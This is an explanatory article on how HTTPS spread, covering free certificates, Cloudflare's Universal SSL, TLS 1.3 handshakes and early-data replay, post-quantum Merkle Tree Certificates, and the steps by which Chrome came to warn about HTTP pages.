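| cPanel plugin | 3.0% | 17.5% | 48.7% |
| Squarespace | under 0.01% | 9.0% | 4.0% |

Hosting companies did more to spread certificates with a few thousand decisions than people who ran their own servers did with a million. Certbot ran at about 1.5 million network addresses and requested certificates for about ten domain names at each. The cPanel plugin ran at only 87,000 addresses but covered more than 700 names at each, because one machine in shared hosting serves hundreds of sites. Squarespace used fewer than 50 addresses for more than five million names.

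Counting names rather than certificates makes cPanel's role look larger than it was. cPanel's certificates covered six names each on average, while Certbot's covered fewer than two. Many of the names on a cPanel certificate probably belonged to the same site, such as separate addresses for its web pages and its mail. By number of certificates, cPanel was only slightly ahead of Certbot.

These shares are now out of date. Let's Encrypt supplied certificates for about 155 million names in January 2019 and now serves more than 750 million websites. Certbot has grown as well. *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (Portnoy and Warren, 2026) describes EFF's work to prepare Certbot and similar software to protect nearly 50 million domains after the recent news about weaknesses in encryption algorithms. If the two counts are comparable, that is about one in fifteen of the sites Let's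 Encrypt serves.

The web server Caddy has a built-in ACME client that obtains certificates by default, and in 2019 nearly every site running on it used HTTPS. Apache offered a similar function as an optional add-on module, but few of its operators had adopted it, even though the same free certificates were available to them. The default does not explain the whole difference, because people who choose a new server such as Caddy probably care more about security than most.

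### Cloudflare's Universal SSL and the unencrypted half

Cloudflare made HTTPS a default more than a year before Let's Encrypt opened to the public. It runs a content delivery network (CDN), a group of servers worldwide that sit between visitors and a site's own server, store copies of the site's pages and block attacks. In September 2014 it introduced Universal SSL, named after the older version of TLS, and gave free certificates to all its customers, including about two million sites that paid it nothing.

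Cloudflare did this without a free CA, because it was big enough to arrange certificates in bulk with commercial CAs. Even in January 2019, Let's Encrypt had certified only 31,000 of the 13.2 million HTTPS names on Cloudflare's servers. So a very large platform could take over the cost on its own. Let's Encrypt mattered more to hosting companies with thin margins and less bargaining power.

Universal SSL also had a serious gap. A visitor's encrypted connection ends at Cloudflare's machine, which decrypts the request and, if it has no copy of the page, fetches one from the site's own server, called the origin. Many origins had no certificate, so Cloudflare fetched their pages over plain HTTP, in a mode called Flexible. Anyone on the network between Cloudflare and the origin could read or change the traffic, including passwords typed into a page that looked secure. The visitor could not detect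 this, because a browser checks only the certificate of the machine it connects to.

Flexible mode did protect the part of the route closest to the visitor, including the café's Wi-Fi and the internet provider. Devices like the ones Citizen Lab found in Telecom Egypt's network could not have altered a page on that part of the route. This was an improvement for sites that would otherwise have stayed on HTTP, but it left visitors worse off than plain HTTP would have if they typed in something private only because they saw a padlock.

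Cloudflare offers two stronger modes. Full mode encrypts the connection to the origin but accepts any certificate, including an impostor's. Full (strict) mode also checks the certificate. Site owners can now get a free certificate for the origin from Let's Encrypt or Cloudflare, and since 2024 Cloudflare has been testing origins and moving sites to a stronger mode where one works. But Cloudflare can still read the traffic in every mode.

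Squarespace didn't have this gap because it ran both the servers and the service in front of them. Cloudflare's customers owned their origin servers, and Cloudflare could not install certificates there, so it could turn on by default only the part of the protection that it controlled.

### Reliance on a few organisations

In 2019 Unified Layer, a hosting group owned by the company behind Bluehost and HostGator, hosted nearly 34 million publicly reachable names with Let's Encrypt certificates, or 27 per cent of all such names. Ten networks hosted half of all names in Let's Encrypt's certificates, and a hundred hosted 80 per cent.

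Aas and colleagues reply that this mostly reflects how concentrated web hosting already was, and they found that certificates from other CAs were only somewhat less concentrated. More than 90 per cent of the HTTPS sites at Unified Layer, Squarespace and WordPress.com's owner, Automattic, used Let's Encrypt, which suggests a company-wide default. Those three networks accounted for 34 per cent of the names. At Amazon and the hosting companies OVH and Hetzner, the figure was around 60 per cent, because customers chose for themselves. So Let's Encrypt probably did not create the concentration in hosting, but it did give the biggest companies' decisions more effect.

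Much of the web depends on Let's Encrypt. In November 2024 its certificates covered 59.1 per cent of all websites, according to figures from the survey company W3Techs cited by ISRG. In January 2022 an error in its validation process forced it to cancel about two million certificates. Owners whose software did not replace them in time risked an outage. ISRG has since added a way for the CA to tell clients to renew early.

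A breakdown at the CA would do less immediate harm than you might expect from these numbers. Browsers can check a certificate's signature without contacting Let's Encrypt, and a client that renews a 90-day certificate after 60 days has a month to try again. New sites would have to wait or use another CA. ACME is an open standard, so a site owner can often switch CAs by changing a few settings. Cloudflare's planned CA will also support ACME, and Linuxiac's *Cloudflare Is Building a Free Public CA to Rival Let’s Encrypt* (2026) presents it as a way to add choice and resilience. But the new CA will belong to a company that millions of sites already depend on for their traffic.

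Some site owners have few alternatives to Let's Encrypt. ISRG is an American organisation and has to follow US sanctions law, so it refuses service to listed people and limits service to some governments. It still serves most people in every country, and in 2019 it was one of only a few CAs that issued certificates for names ending in .ir, Iran's national domain. Nearly all of the 792,000 HTTPS names there used Let's Encrypt. A change in American policy could leave those sites with almost no CA that would issue them certificates.

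Funding is another weak point. In 2023 ISRG took in $5.2 million, spent $7.8 million, and ended the year with net assets of $3.4 million, enough for about five months at that rate of spending. It returned to a surplus in 2024. Companies benefit from Let's Encrypt whether or not they sponsor it. The same problem kept the blogger's readers from paying for HTTPS, though there are fewer sponsors and each has more at stake. Aas has written that people may forget to support a service they never have to think about.

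### Certificates for phishing sites

Aas and colleagues say the most frequent complaint about Let's Encrypt is that criminals use its certificates for phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. They accept that this happens. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by 2019, and Let's Encrypt had issued many of their certificates. Critics wanted CAs to refuse certificates to such sites. The price and paperwork of the old system had been a small obstacle for someone who needed a new domain every few days, though they were never meant to test applicants' honesty.

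For a time, Let's Encrypt checked each domain against Google's Safe Browsing, a list of dangerous sites, before it issued a certificate. It later stopped, and Aas and colleagues defend the decision mainly by arguing that a CA does not see what is on a website. A fraudster can get a certificate for an empty site and put up the fake bank page an hour later. A CA's only sanction is also too broad, because it can only deny a certificate to the whole domain. If a single advertisement on a news site carried malicious code, cancelling the certificate would cut off readers from the whole site. Browsers can check a page as it loads and block only that page.

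This argument is strong when the danger is in a site's content, but weaker when it is in the name, because a CA does see the name. Some phishing names are crude imitations of a well-known bank's name, and refusing them would stop some fraud. But automated screening would also reject honest sites with similar names, and Let's Encrypt doesn't have the staff to hear millions of appeals. It does publish every certificate in public logs, so banks can watch for imitations of their names and report them to browser makers and hosting companies.

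Refusing a certificate would also have done little in 2015, when a phishing site could run on HTTP like most of the web. Refusal became a stronger penalty as HTTPS spread and browsers began to warn about sites without it. By then, a CA that judged content would have been deciding which sites people could visit without a warning, and wrongly refusing an honest site owner would have hurt them far more than in 2015.

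## TLS 1.3 and the delay that encryption adds

Free certificates and hosting defaults did not make encrypted pages load faster. The processor load from encryption had largely disappeared before Let's Encrypt opened, but the handshake delay took longer to fix and may now be returning.

### Processor time

In January 2010 Gmail made HTTPS the default for all its users. ImperialViolet's *Overclocking SSL* (2010), a write-up of a talk by Google engineer Adam Langley, reported that Google needed no extra machines or special hardware for the change. Besides the processor load of under 1 per cent mentioned earlier, TLS used less than 10 KB of memory per connection and added less than 2 per cent to network traffic. One processor core could handle about 1,500 handshakes a second, or one every two-thirds of a millisecond. But a handshake at that time also needed two round trips between the browser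 and the server. If each round trip took 100 ms, the two together took 200 ms, which is 300 times as long as the processor's work.

Gmail was a favourable case. People keep it open for hours, so one handshake serves many requests. Google had also patched OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, to cut its memory use per connection from about 50 KB to about 5 KB. The figure of 1,500 handshakes also assumed 1,024-bit RSA keys, which are too short to be safe today.

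Better hardware helped sites with less engineering talent than Google. Companies with heavy traffic used to buy dedicated encryption devices, which made HTTPS a premium option, according to an InfoQ article on new processor instructions. Those instructions let ordinary servers do the work. Intel's 2010 chips already had instructions for AES, the cipher that encrypts most web traffic after the handshake.

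### Counting round trips

The time a round trip takes depends mostly on distance, so a faster processor does not shorten it. *Network Impact of Post-Quantum Certificate Chain sizes on Time to First Byte* (Chou and Cao, 2026) gives typical times of 10 to 40 ms within a region, 40 to 90 ms across a continent and 120 to 200 ms or more between continents.

Suppose a round trip between a visitor's browser and bakery.example takes 100 ms. Over plain HTTP, the browser first opens a connection using TCP, the protocol that puts data in order and resends whatever the network loses. The browser sends an opening message and the server acknowledges it, which takes one round trip. The browser then sends its request, and the first byte of the page arrives 200 ms after the start.

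TLS 1.2, the version in general use before 2018, adds two round trips between opening the connection and sending the request:

1. The browser sends a "ClientHello", which lists the TLS versions and algorithms it supports. The server replies with its choices, its certificate and its half of a key agreement. In a key agreement each side sends a public value and keeps a private one, and both can calculate the same secret key, while an eavesdropper who sees only the public values cannot.
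2. The browser checks the certificate and sends its own half of the key agreement, followed by a "Finished" message that lets the server confirm that nobody altered the exchange. The server replies with a "Finished" message of its own.

The browser can now send its request, and the page starts to arrive at 400 ms.

In TLS 1.3, the browser sends its half of the key agreement in the ClientHello, before the server has chosen a method, so the server can calculate the key immediately. The server sends back its own half, followed by its certificate, a signature over the handshake and its "Finished" message, all three encrypted. The browser then sends its own "Finished" message together with its request, and the page starts to arrive at 300 ms.

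The browser has to guess which key-agreement method the server supports. If it guesses wrong, the server makes it start again, and the time saved is lost. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current edition of the standard, also drops many old algorithms, which leaves fewer possible mismatches between browser and server.

| Connection | Round trips before the request | First byte of the page |
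|---|---|---|
| Plain HTTP | 1 | 200 ms |
| TLS 1.2, first visit | 3 | 400 ms |
| TLS 1.3, first visit | 2 | 300 ms |
| TLS 1.3, return visit with early data | 1 | 200 ms |
| HTTP/3, first connection | 1 | 200 ms |
| HTTP/3, return visit with early data | 0 | 100 ms |

These times exclude the DNS lookup and the server's own work. HTTP/3 saves another round trip by replacing TCP with QUIC, a protocol that opens the connection and does the TLS 1.3 handshake in the same messages.

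Some connections avoided TLS 1.2's second round trip long before 2018. A browser that had recently visited a site could resume its earlier session with a shorter handshake, and Google saw browsers try this about half the time in 2010. The ImperialViolet post also describes False Start, a change to Chrome that cut a full handshake to one round trip by sending the request before the server's last handshake message arrived. TLS 1.3 made the one-round-trip full handshake part of the standard.

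### Early data and replay

After a TLS 1.3 handshake, the server can give the browser a ticket that identifies a secret key for the next visit. When the browser returns, it can use this key to encrypt a request and send it with the ClientHello. Because this request, called early data, doesn't wait for the handshake to finish, an encrypted return visit needs no more round trips than plain HTTP.

In an ordinary handshake, the server contributes a fresh random value to the session's keys, so messages copied from an old connection are useless on a new one. The browser sends early data before the server has contributed this value, so an attacker on the network can copy the message and send it again. The attacker can't read the message, but the server can, and the bakery may fill the same order for 20 loaves twice.

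One way a server can defend against replay is to remember the ClientHello messages it has received and reject early data that comes with a duplicate. The server keeps this record only for a limited time because it would otherwise grow indefinitely, according to *Anti-replay protection* in the manual for the GnuTLS encryption library.

Replays are harder to stop at a site with several data centres. *TLS 1.3 0-RTT and Anti-Replay* describes an attack that works when the centres do not accept each other's tickets. The attacker sends the bakery order to both centres. Centre A processes it, but the attacker blocks the reply. Centre B rejects the early data and asks for a full handshake, which the browser completes. The browser then sends the order again, as it would after a network fault. The bakery receives two orders, although each centre has processed the order only once.

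Servers should therefore accept early data only for requests that are safe to repeat, such as fetching a page. For orders, payments and anything else that changes a record, they must either refuse early data or wait for the handshake to finish before acting. The encryption software cannot always distinguish these requests. Trail of Bits' *What Application Developers Need To Know About TLS Early Data (0RTT)* (2019) warns that merely updating a TLS library can expose an application that has no replay defences of its own.

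Someone who records early data and later steals the server's ticket keys may also be able to decrypt it. TLS 1.3 removed one round trip without weakening the protection, but using early data to remove another does weaken it.

### HTTP/2 as a reason to encrypt

HTTP/2, which the IETF published in 2015, let site owners make an encrypted site faster than an unencrypted one. It grew out of SPDY, a Google protocol that Chrome and Google's servers were already using in 2010. The HTTP/2 standard permits unencrypted connections, but the major browsers support it only over TLS. One reason is that some network equipment breaks readable traffic that doesn't follow the old HTTP format, and encryption hides the new format from it. Another is that the browser and server can agree during the TLS handshake to use HTTP/2, which avoids an extra round trip.

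Suppose the bakery's page has 60 tiny icons. Under the older HTTP/1.1, a browser typically opens up to six connections to a server, and each carries one request at a time. The page arrives at 200 ms, and the icons then take at least ten rounds of requests, or 1,000 ms, so the last icon arrives at 1,200 ms or later. With HTTP/2 over TLS 1.2, the page does not arrive until 400 ms, but the browser can then request all 60 icons at once over one connection. If they are small enough for the server to send in one burst, they arrive at about 500 ms.

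This example suits HTTP/2 unusually well. A page with one large photograph would gain almost nothing and still have to wait for the handshake. Many site owners had already combined their icons into a single file to avoid the problem. On an unreliable mobile connection, one lost packet can also hold up every file, because they all share the same TCP connection.

For pages with many small files, though, the incentive was real, including for owners like the blogger, who gained little from readers' privacy but might attract more readers with a faster site.

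### TLS 1.3 arrived late

TLS 1.3 came too late to have started the spread of HTTPS, though it could have contributed to the last part of the rise. Rescorla (2018) published the standard in August 2018, when Cloudflare's Universal SSL was nearly four years old and Let's Encrypt had been open to the public for more than two years. Some companies tried drafts of TLS 1.3 before it was final, but most of the sites that Universal SSL and Let's Encrypt had already moved to HTTPS started with the slower handshake.

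Lower delay may still have mattered before TLS 1.3, because faster cryptographic processing, session resumption and HTTP/2 were all available by 2015. CDNs also reduced delay. Chou and Cao estimate that a round trip to a CDN server takes 10 to 50 ms for most users, so even TLS 1.2's two round trips take only 20 to 100 ms.

Cloudflare's *Keeping the Internet fast and secure* (2025) reports that TLS 1.3 took years longer to deploy than the company had hoped, because some servers and network equipment failed when they received messages they did not recognise. The designers worked around this by making the new handshake resemble the old one. A TLS 1.3 ClientHello gives its version as 1.2 in the original version field and lists the versions the client supports in a separate field that older servers ignore.

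Most human connections to Cloudflare's network now use TLS 1.3. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of them use a key-agreement method designed to withstand quantum computers, which browsers offer only with TLS 1.3. TLS 1.3's share could be lower elsewhere, because Cloudflare updates its servers centrally.

The new handshake saves a visitor one round trip, which might be 20 ms to a nearby CDN or 200 ms to another continent. But many connections resume an earlier session instead of making a full handshake. Chou and Cao found that, in traffic at an American supercomputing centre, 80 to 90 per cent of connections to CDNs were resumed. Resumption and the use of TLS 1.3 rose together over 16 months, although this does not show that one caused the other.

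### Post-quantum signatures are much larger

A powerful enough quantum computer could break RSA and ECDSA, the two signature algorithms in today's certificates, and let an attacker impersonate any website. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for replacing all such algorithms from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI. The new key agreement protects recorded traffic from later decryption, but websites still prove their identity with the old signatures.

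The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, a signature algorithm that the US standards agency has approved, but its signatures and keys are much larger. A typical handshake contains five signatures and two public keys. The server signs the handshake, the CA signs the site's certificate, and another CA key signs the intermediate certificate. The other two signatures come from the public logs of certificates. The public keys belong to the website and the intermediate certificate. ISRG's *A Post-Quantum Future for Let's Encrypt* gives the sizes in the first two columns below, and the last column adds them up:

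| Algorithm | One signature | One public key | Five signatures and two keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 448 bytes |
| RSA-2048 | 256 bytes | 256 bytes | 1,792 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 1,312 bytes | 14,724 bytes |

The last total matters because a server on a new TCP connection sends only about 14 KB before waiting for the browser to confirm that the data has arrived. The signatures and keys would slightly exceed that limit even without the certificates' domain names, dates and other contents. The server would need an extra round trip, so the bakery's page would arrive at 400 ms, as it did under TLS 1.2. Resumed sessions would avoid the delay because they do not send certificates.

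Large certificates also cause connections to fail. In 2021 Cloudflare added dummy data to its certificates to measure the effect. *Bytes server -> client*, a message to an IETF mailing list, reports that adding less than 9 KB slowed handshakes by about 15 per cent, and that failures rose steeply once the extra data passed 10 KB. Chrome's developers had set 10 per cent as the largest slowdown they would accept.

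Site owners would again have to accept slower sites, this time for protection against a machine that does not yet exist. Google announced in *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) that Chrome had no immediate plan to accept ordinary certificates with post-quantum signatures. Google, Cloudflare and others are instead redesigning certificates so that most of the signatures do not have to be sent in the handshake.

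### How Merkle Tree Certificates save space

With Merkle Tree Certificates, a CA signs a large batch of certificates at once. It hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one hash remains. The CA signs this last hash, called the tree head. Browsers download signed tree heads in the background and check them before they are needed.

If the bakery's certificate is number 3 in a batch of eight, the server sends it during the handshake with three hashes: one for certificate 4, one for the pair 1–2, and one for the group 5–8. The browser hashes the bakery's certificate and combines the result with each of these in turn. If the final result matches the tree head the browser already has, the certificate was in the batch. Changing even one letter of the certificate would produce a different head.

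These accompanying hashes are called an inclusion proof. Each takes 32 bytes, and doubling the batch adds only one more, so for a batch of *N* certificates:

> proof size = 32 × log₂(*N*) bytes

With a batch of 2²⁴ certificates (about 17 million), the proof takes 768 bytes. The server must also send its ML-DSA-44 public key (1,312 bytes) and a handshake signature (2,420 bytes), which brings the total to 4,500 bytes. That is less than a third of 14,724 bytes and well within the 14 KB limit. ECDSA needs only 448 bytes for its signatures and keys, and Chou and Cao report that whole ECDSA certificate chains usually take 2 to 4 KB. These figures are hard to reconcile with ISRG's description of the result as smaller than today's handshake.

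The design also makes the separate log signatures unnecessary, because the tree is a public log and a certificate cannot exist outside it. In the draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), other organisations check that the CA only ever adds to the log, and they sign it as well.

A browser that has been offline may lack the latest tree head, and a new certificate may not be covered by one yet. In either case, the server sends a larger certificate that includes the signatures. Apple's rules require three, according to *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026). If each uses ML-DSA-44, they add 7,260 bytes and bring the total to nearly 12,000, just inside the limit.

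Cloudflare and Chrome have tried the compact form on real traffic, using 1,000 domains and half the users of a test version of Chrome. Valenta's *MTC experiment early results* reports a median time of 105 ms, compared with 116 ms for ordinary certificates. Few browsers had out-of-date tree heads. Network equipment did not interfere, because TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate, which hides the new format. But the experiment used today's small signatures. A post-quantum key and signature would add about 3,600 bytes to each handshake, which could reduce or cancel the 11 ms gain.

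The planned dates have already moved earlier. In February 2026, Google expected to set up the wider programme for CAs in the third quarter of 2027. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, Google said it was working with CAs to make the certificates available very early in 2027 and preparing to drop some older CA keys that March. Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) gives early February as its target.

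Smaller handshakes make administration more complicated. A server will need both the compact and the larger certificate and must choose between them for each visitor. Cloudflare expects the certificates to last only about a week, so an owner who installs them by hand would have to do it about fifty times a year. ACME clients can take over this work once their developers add support, as Let's Encrypt has asked them to.

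## Browser warnings, from a search ranking signal in 2014 to Chrome's permission prompt in 2026

By 2016 the owner of a small site could get a free certificate and have software renew it, but the blogger with 10,000 readers still gained almost nothing from switching. Browser makers gave such owners a reason to switch by making plain HTTP less attractive. Google, which runs both Chrome and the most popular search engine, started in 2014 by making HTTPS a search ranking signal, a change visitors could not see. In October 2026 it finished making Chrome ask users for permission before opening a public HTTP page.

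### The steps in order

The table shows how common HTTPS was at each step. The figures up to 2017 are for Firefox and come from Cloudflare's *HTTPS or bust* (2018), and the later ones are for Chrome. The two sets are only roughly comparable, partly because Firefox collected data only from users who opted in. Felt and colleagues put these users at 0.7 per cent of people using its ordinary version.

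| Date | Step | Pages loaded over HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google's search engine starts to favour HTTPS pages slightly | 32% |
| February 2015 | Chrome's developers announce that some features will work only over HTTPS | 34% |
| January 2017 | Chrome shows "Not secure" on HTTP pages with password or card forms | 52% |
| October 2017 | Chrome also shows it when someone types into an HTTP page, and on all HTTP pages in private browsing | about 63% |
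| July 2018 | Chrome shows it on every HTTP page | 76% on Android, 85% on ChromeOS |
| 2021–2022 | Chrome offers an optional prompt before HTTP pages | over 90%, except on Linux |
| 2023 | Chrome replaces the padlock and tries HTTPS first for every page | 90–95% |
| October 2026 | Chrome turns on the prompt for everyone | about 97% or more on public sites (2025) |

According to Google's *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014), the new signal affected fewer than 1 per cent of searches and counted for less than the quality of a page's content, though Google said it might give HTTPS more weight later. HTTPS's share in Firefox rose only from 31.7 to 32.3 per cent over the next four months, when most site owners still had to buy a certificate and install it by hand.

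The limits on features mattered more to people building new sites. Chrome's list included access to the visitor's location, camera and microphone. This access is especially risky over HTTP, because someone on the network can insert a script that uses whatever access the visitor has given the site. Mozilla announced a similar policy in April 2015. Fortune (2015) quotes a document by two Mozilla engineers, Richard Barnes and Martin Thomson, who wanted to make it "less appealing to deploy new things over HTTP". Barnes (2015), who later co-wrote the ACME standard, said the goal was to send web developers a message. In January 2018 Mozilla restricted all new features for web pages to HTTPS.

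A bakery site that used the visitor's location to find the nearest shop would have had to switch to HTTPS, but a blog with only text and pictures would have lost nothing by staying on HTTP.

### Why Chrome waited to label every HTTP page

Chrome's security team proposed marking all HTTP pages as insecure in December 2014. Browsers at the time warned about an expired certificate but showed a neutral icon, or none, for HTTP, so a site with faulty encryption looked more dangerous than a site with no encryption.

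The proposal suggested tying each step to how much people used HTTPS. Browsers might mark HTTP pages as "dubious" once HTTPS passed 65 per cent and "non-secure" at 75 per cent, then stop marking HTTPS pages at 85 per cent. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, preserves the proposal in *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure*.

The reason for waiting is that the number of warnings depends on how common HTTP is:

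> warnings per day = pages opened per day × HTTP's share of pages

If Chrome had warned about every HTTP page, someone who opened 100 pages a day would have seen about 68 warnings a day in December 2014, 48 in January 2017 and 30 in February 2018. At 68 a day, most of the warnings would have been on familiar pages where nothing seemed to go wrong, and people would have learned to ignore them. Emily Schechter, the product manager for Chrome's security team, cited research in *Moving Towards a More Secure Web* (2016) showing that people stop noticing warnings that appear too often, but also that they do not take a missing "secure" icon as a warning. Chrome therefore needed a visible warning, but could not yet show it on every HTTP page.

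Competition was another reason. Vela, a Google engineer, objected on a web standards mailing list that if Chrome called the New York Times insecure, readers would switch to Firefox, which showed no such warning. They might also think the site would give them malware. A browser that warned about HTTP looked faulty while many respected sites used it, but once few did, users were more likely to blame the site.

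In *Here's how broken today's web will feel in Chrome's secure-by-default future* (September 2016), security researcher Hunt switched on Chrome's hidden setting for marking all HTTP pages and visited everyday websites to show how many would be marked.

Chrome's developers started with the pages where interception could do the most harm. In January 2017 they added a warning only to HTTP pages that collected passwords or card numbers, which kept the warning rare even though almost half of all page loads still used HTTP. They extended it to other cases that October and to the remaining HTTP pages in July 2018.

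The label was still mild, with grey text beside the address. Schechter (2018) explained in *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* that HTTP had been too common for a strong red warning on every HTTP page. From October 2018 the text turned red when someone typed into an HTTP page. Chrome was more cautious than the 2014 proposal, which had suggested the full warning at 75 per cent. The developers planned to show the red text on all HTTP pages eventually, but set no date.

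The delay also gave site owners time to get cheaper HTTPS. By the time Chrome first showed the "Not secure" label, Cloudflare had offered free certificates for more than two years and Let's Encrypt for just over one. If Chrome had shown the label in 2014, it would have penalised many small sites for not buying a certificate that cost more than their hosting. *Inside "MOAR TLS"* (Schechter, 2017) describes a Google project that looked for obstacles to HTTPS and tried to remove them.

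### What visitors noticed and understood

Many visitors did not understand the icons that the label replaced. Felt, Reeder and colleagues collected 1,329 responses for *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* between May and September 2015, using a Chrome extension that asked people about the icon beside the address as they browsed. Most people who saw the green padlock on an HTTPS page connected it with security. Of the 596 who saw the white page icon that marked HTTP, only 21 per cent said it meant the page was not secure. Another 8 per cent said it marked a regular web page, and 9 per cent took it for the website's own logo or a blank placeholder for it.

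These respondents probably knew more than most people. Ninety per cent were men, and many had found the survey through technology news sites. The researchers therefore expected ordinary Chrome users to do worse.

They then tested new wording on 6,462 Americans, who each saw a mock address bar. Of those who saw a black circle and the word "http", 40 per cent said they would feel "not at all safe" on the website, compared with 58 per cent of those who saw the same circle with "Not secure". The wording clearly changed how people judged the page when a survey directed their attention to it, but the test could not show whether they would notice the words while shopping. In an earlier laboratory study that Felt and colleagues reviewed, nobody withheld their password when asked to log in to their bank over HTTP.

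People who noticed the padlock often thought it meant more than a secure connection. *It builds trust with the customers*, by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, reports a survey of 1,880 American Chrome users in which only 11 per cent understood the padlock to mean a secure connection and nothing else. About half thought it meant they could safely enter data on the site. Carroll's *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* reports that just 5 per cent of British adults understood the padlock.

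Most phishing sites also had a padlock by then, so the misunderstanding could help criminals. The FBI advised people in 2019 not to trust a site just because it had a padlock, according to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*. Google removed the word "Secure" from beside the padlock in September 2018. Cloudflare expected the padlock itself to go in January 2019, but it stayed until 2023, when Chrome 117 replaced it with a picture of two sliders, which people associate with settings.

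von Zezschwitz and colleagues also tested the replacement. They showed each person a picture of an unfamiliar online shop and asked whether they would probably continue with an order. With the padlock, 74 per cent said yes. With the sliders 53 per cent did, and with no icon 50 per cent. Much of the difference came from people who mentioned that the padlock was missing, only about one in five of whom would have continued.

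That is a large effect, but the survey asked people to judge the shop's security, which probably made them look for the padlock. It also recorded what they said they would do, with no money at stake. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) measured what people did when a different indicator disappeared. At the time, Chrome showed a company's legal name beside the address if the site had one of the expensive certificates for which a CA checks the company. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the name from 1 per cent of its ordinary users, and the researchers compared them with another 1 per cent who could still see it.

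Each group had millions of people. Those who could not see the name were about as likely as those who could to submit forms, use saved card details, download files and stay on the page, but they clicked less often for information about the site. The experiment suggests that surveys can overstate the effect of small icons, though it does not show how people would react to a missing padlock, which is a more familiar symbol. Thompson and colleagues recommended active warnings, such as full-page ones, instead of reassuring symbols.

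### Why a label that visitors missed could still move owners

The label was also meant for site owners. Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*, which announced the July 2018 change, explained that the label informed visitors and motivated owners to improve their sites. Owners who opened their own site in Chrome would see "Not secure" beside its name and could imagine customers leaving. Cloudflare warned owners that visitors who saw the label would be less likely to trust a site, and urged them to switch to HTTPS by July. Cloudflare sells services to website owners, so it had an interest in persuading them to take the warning seriously.

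Suppose the bakery takes $2,000 a month in online orders, and the baker fears that the label will drive away one customer in fifty. She would expect to lose $480 a year. Switching to HTTPS would cost her very little, because by 2018 many hosting companies let customers turn it on with a checkbox. Switching makes sense even if the label would really cost her only $48 a year.

In Ozment and Schechter's terms, free certificates and automation had lowered *cᵢ*, the owner's cost of adopting HTTPS. The label raised *bᵢ(A)*, the owner's benefit, because adopting HTTPS now also removed a warning. Readers still paid the blogger nothing for a private connection, but without HTTPS the blogger now risked losing some of them. The label worked only on owners who cared about losing visitors and still maintained their sites.

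Large sites switched to HTTPS while Google was increasing the pressure. Of the 100 most popular websites, 37 used HTTPS by default around the time of the September 2016 announcement, and 83 did by July 2018. Certificates also became much easier to get in those two years, so the increase can't be attributed to the labels alone.

### From a label to a permission prompt

By about 2020 HTTPS use in Chrome had almost stopped rising. Google's *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a label could not protect people from the remaining HTTP pages: people can overlook it, it never appears on pages that immediately redirect to another address, and it appears only after the browser has sent and received data.

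The last two problems can affect a site that seems to use HTTPS. Suppose an old link leads to http://bakery.example, and the bakery's server immediately redirects to the HTTPS version. The visitor sees only the secure page, but the first request was unencrypted. An attacker on the café's Wi-Fi could have answered it before the bakery did and sent the visitor to a fake shop. The fake shop could have a valid certificate for its own domain, so Chrome would show no warning there either.

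Chrome's developers first tried to avoid such requests without involving the visitor. Thompson's *Intent to Ship* (May 2023) announced that Chrome would try HTTPS first for every page, even when a link specified HTTP, and quickly fall back to HTTP if that failed. Bitdefender's *Google Chrome to Forcibly Upgrade All HTTP Navigations to HTTPS* (2023) quotes an estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of traffic still used HTTP. The change reached all ordinary users on 16 October, according to Vumetric's *Google Chrome now auto-upgrades to secure connections for all users* (2023).

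Automatic upgrades required nothing of visitors and worked even when a site's owner had forgotten to update old links. But they protected people only if nobody interfered with the connection, because an attacker who blocked the HTTPS attempt could make Chrome fall back to HTTP without the visitor knowing. Chrome had to stop before falling back to prevent this on sites that had not already instructed browsers never to use HTTP.

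An optional setting, "Always Use Secure Connections", already did this. In July 2021, Chromium announced a mode that would show a full-page warning before any site without HTTPS (quoted in Willison, 2021). Chromium planned it for version 94, but Google now gives 2022 as the setting's launch date. With the setting on, Chrome tries HTTPS, and if it cannot connect, it warns that attackers could see or change what the visitor sends and receives. The visitor can then continue to the site or go back.

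Turning this on for everyone again raised the problem of showing warnings too often. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a simple version would interrupt about one page load in 50, so someone who opened 100 pages a day would see about 14 prompts a week. Chrome's developers made two main changes to reduce this number.

To avoid repeating its warning about an HTTP site, Chrome remembers a visitor's choice to continue for 15 days and restarts the count at each visit, as Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome's "Ask-before-HTTP" warning* explains. Someone who reads an HTTP news site every morning may see the prompt only once. But if an attacker interferes with that site a month later, the reader gets no new prompt.

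The other was to exempt private addresses, such as 192.168.0.1, which many homes use for their Wi-Fi router. A CA cannot certify such an address because it belongs to a different device on every network. An attacker would also have to be on the same local network to interfere. Private addresses accounted for much of the remaining HTTP traffic. Excluding them raised HTTPS's share from 84 to nearly 97 per cent on Linux and from 95 to 98 per cent on Windows.

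Google tested this version on a small percentage of users in Chrome 141. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. Google also contacted the organisations responsible for the most HTTP page loads. Many of them used HTTP only for redirects and could switch fairly easily, but had never considered it because neither they nor their visitors saw a problem.

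In April 2026 Google planned to turn on the prompt for the more than 1 billion people who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection against dangerous sites. By 21 October it had extended the prompt to everyone. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes early figures showing that nearly 95 per cent of desktop users saw no warning in a given week, and less than 1 per cent saw three or more. Phone users saw even fewer warnings. The prompt is therefore rare enough not to annoy most people, but these figures don't measure how many people turn back when they see it.

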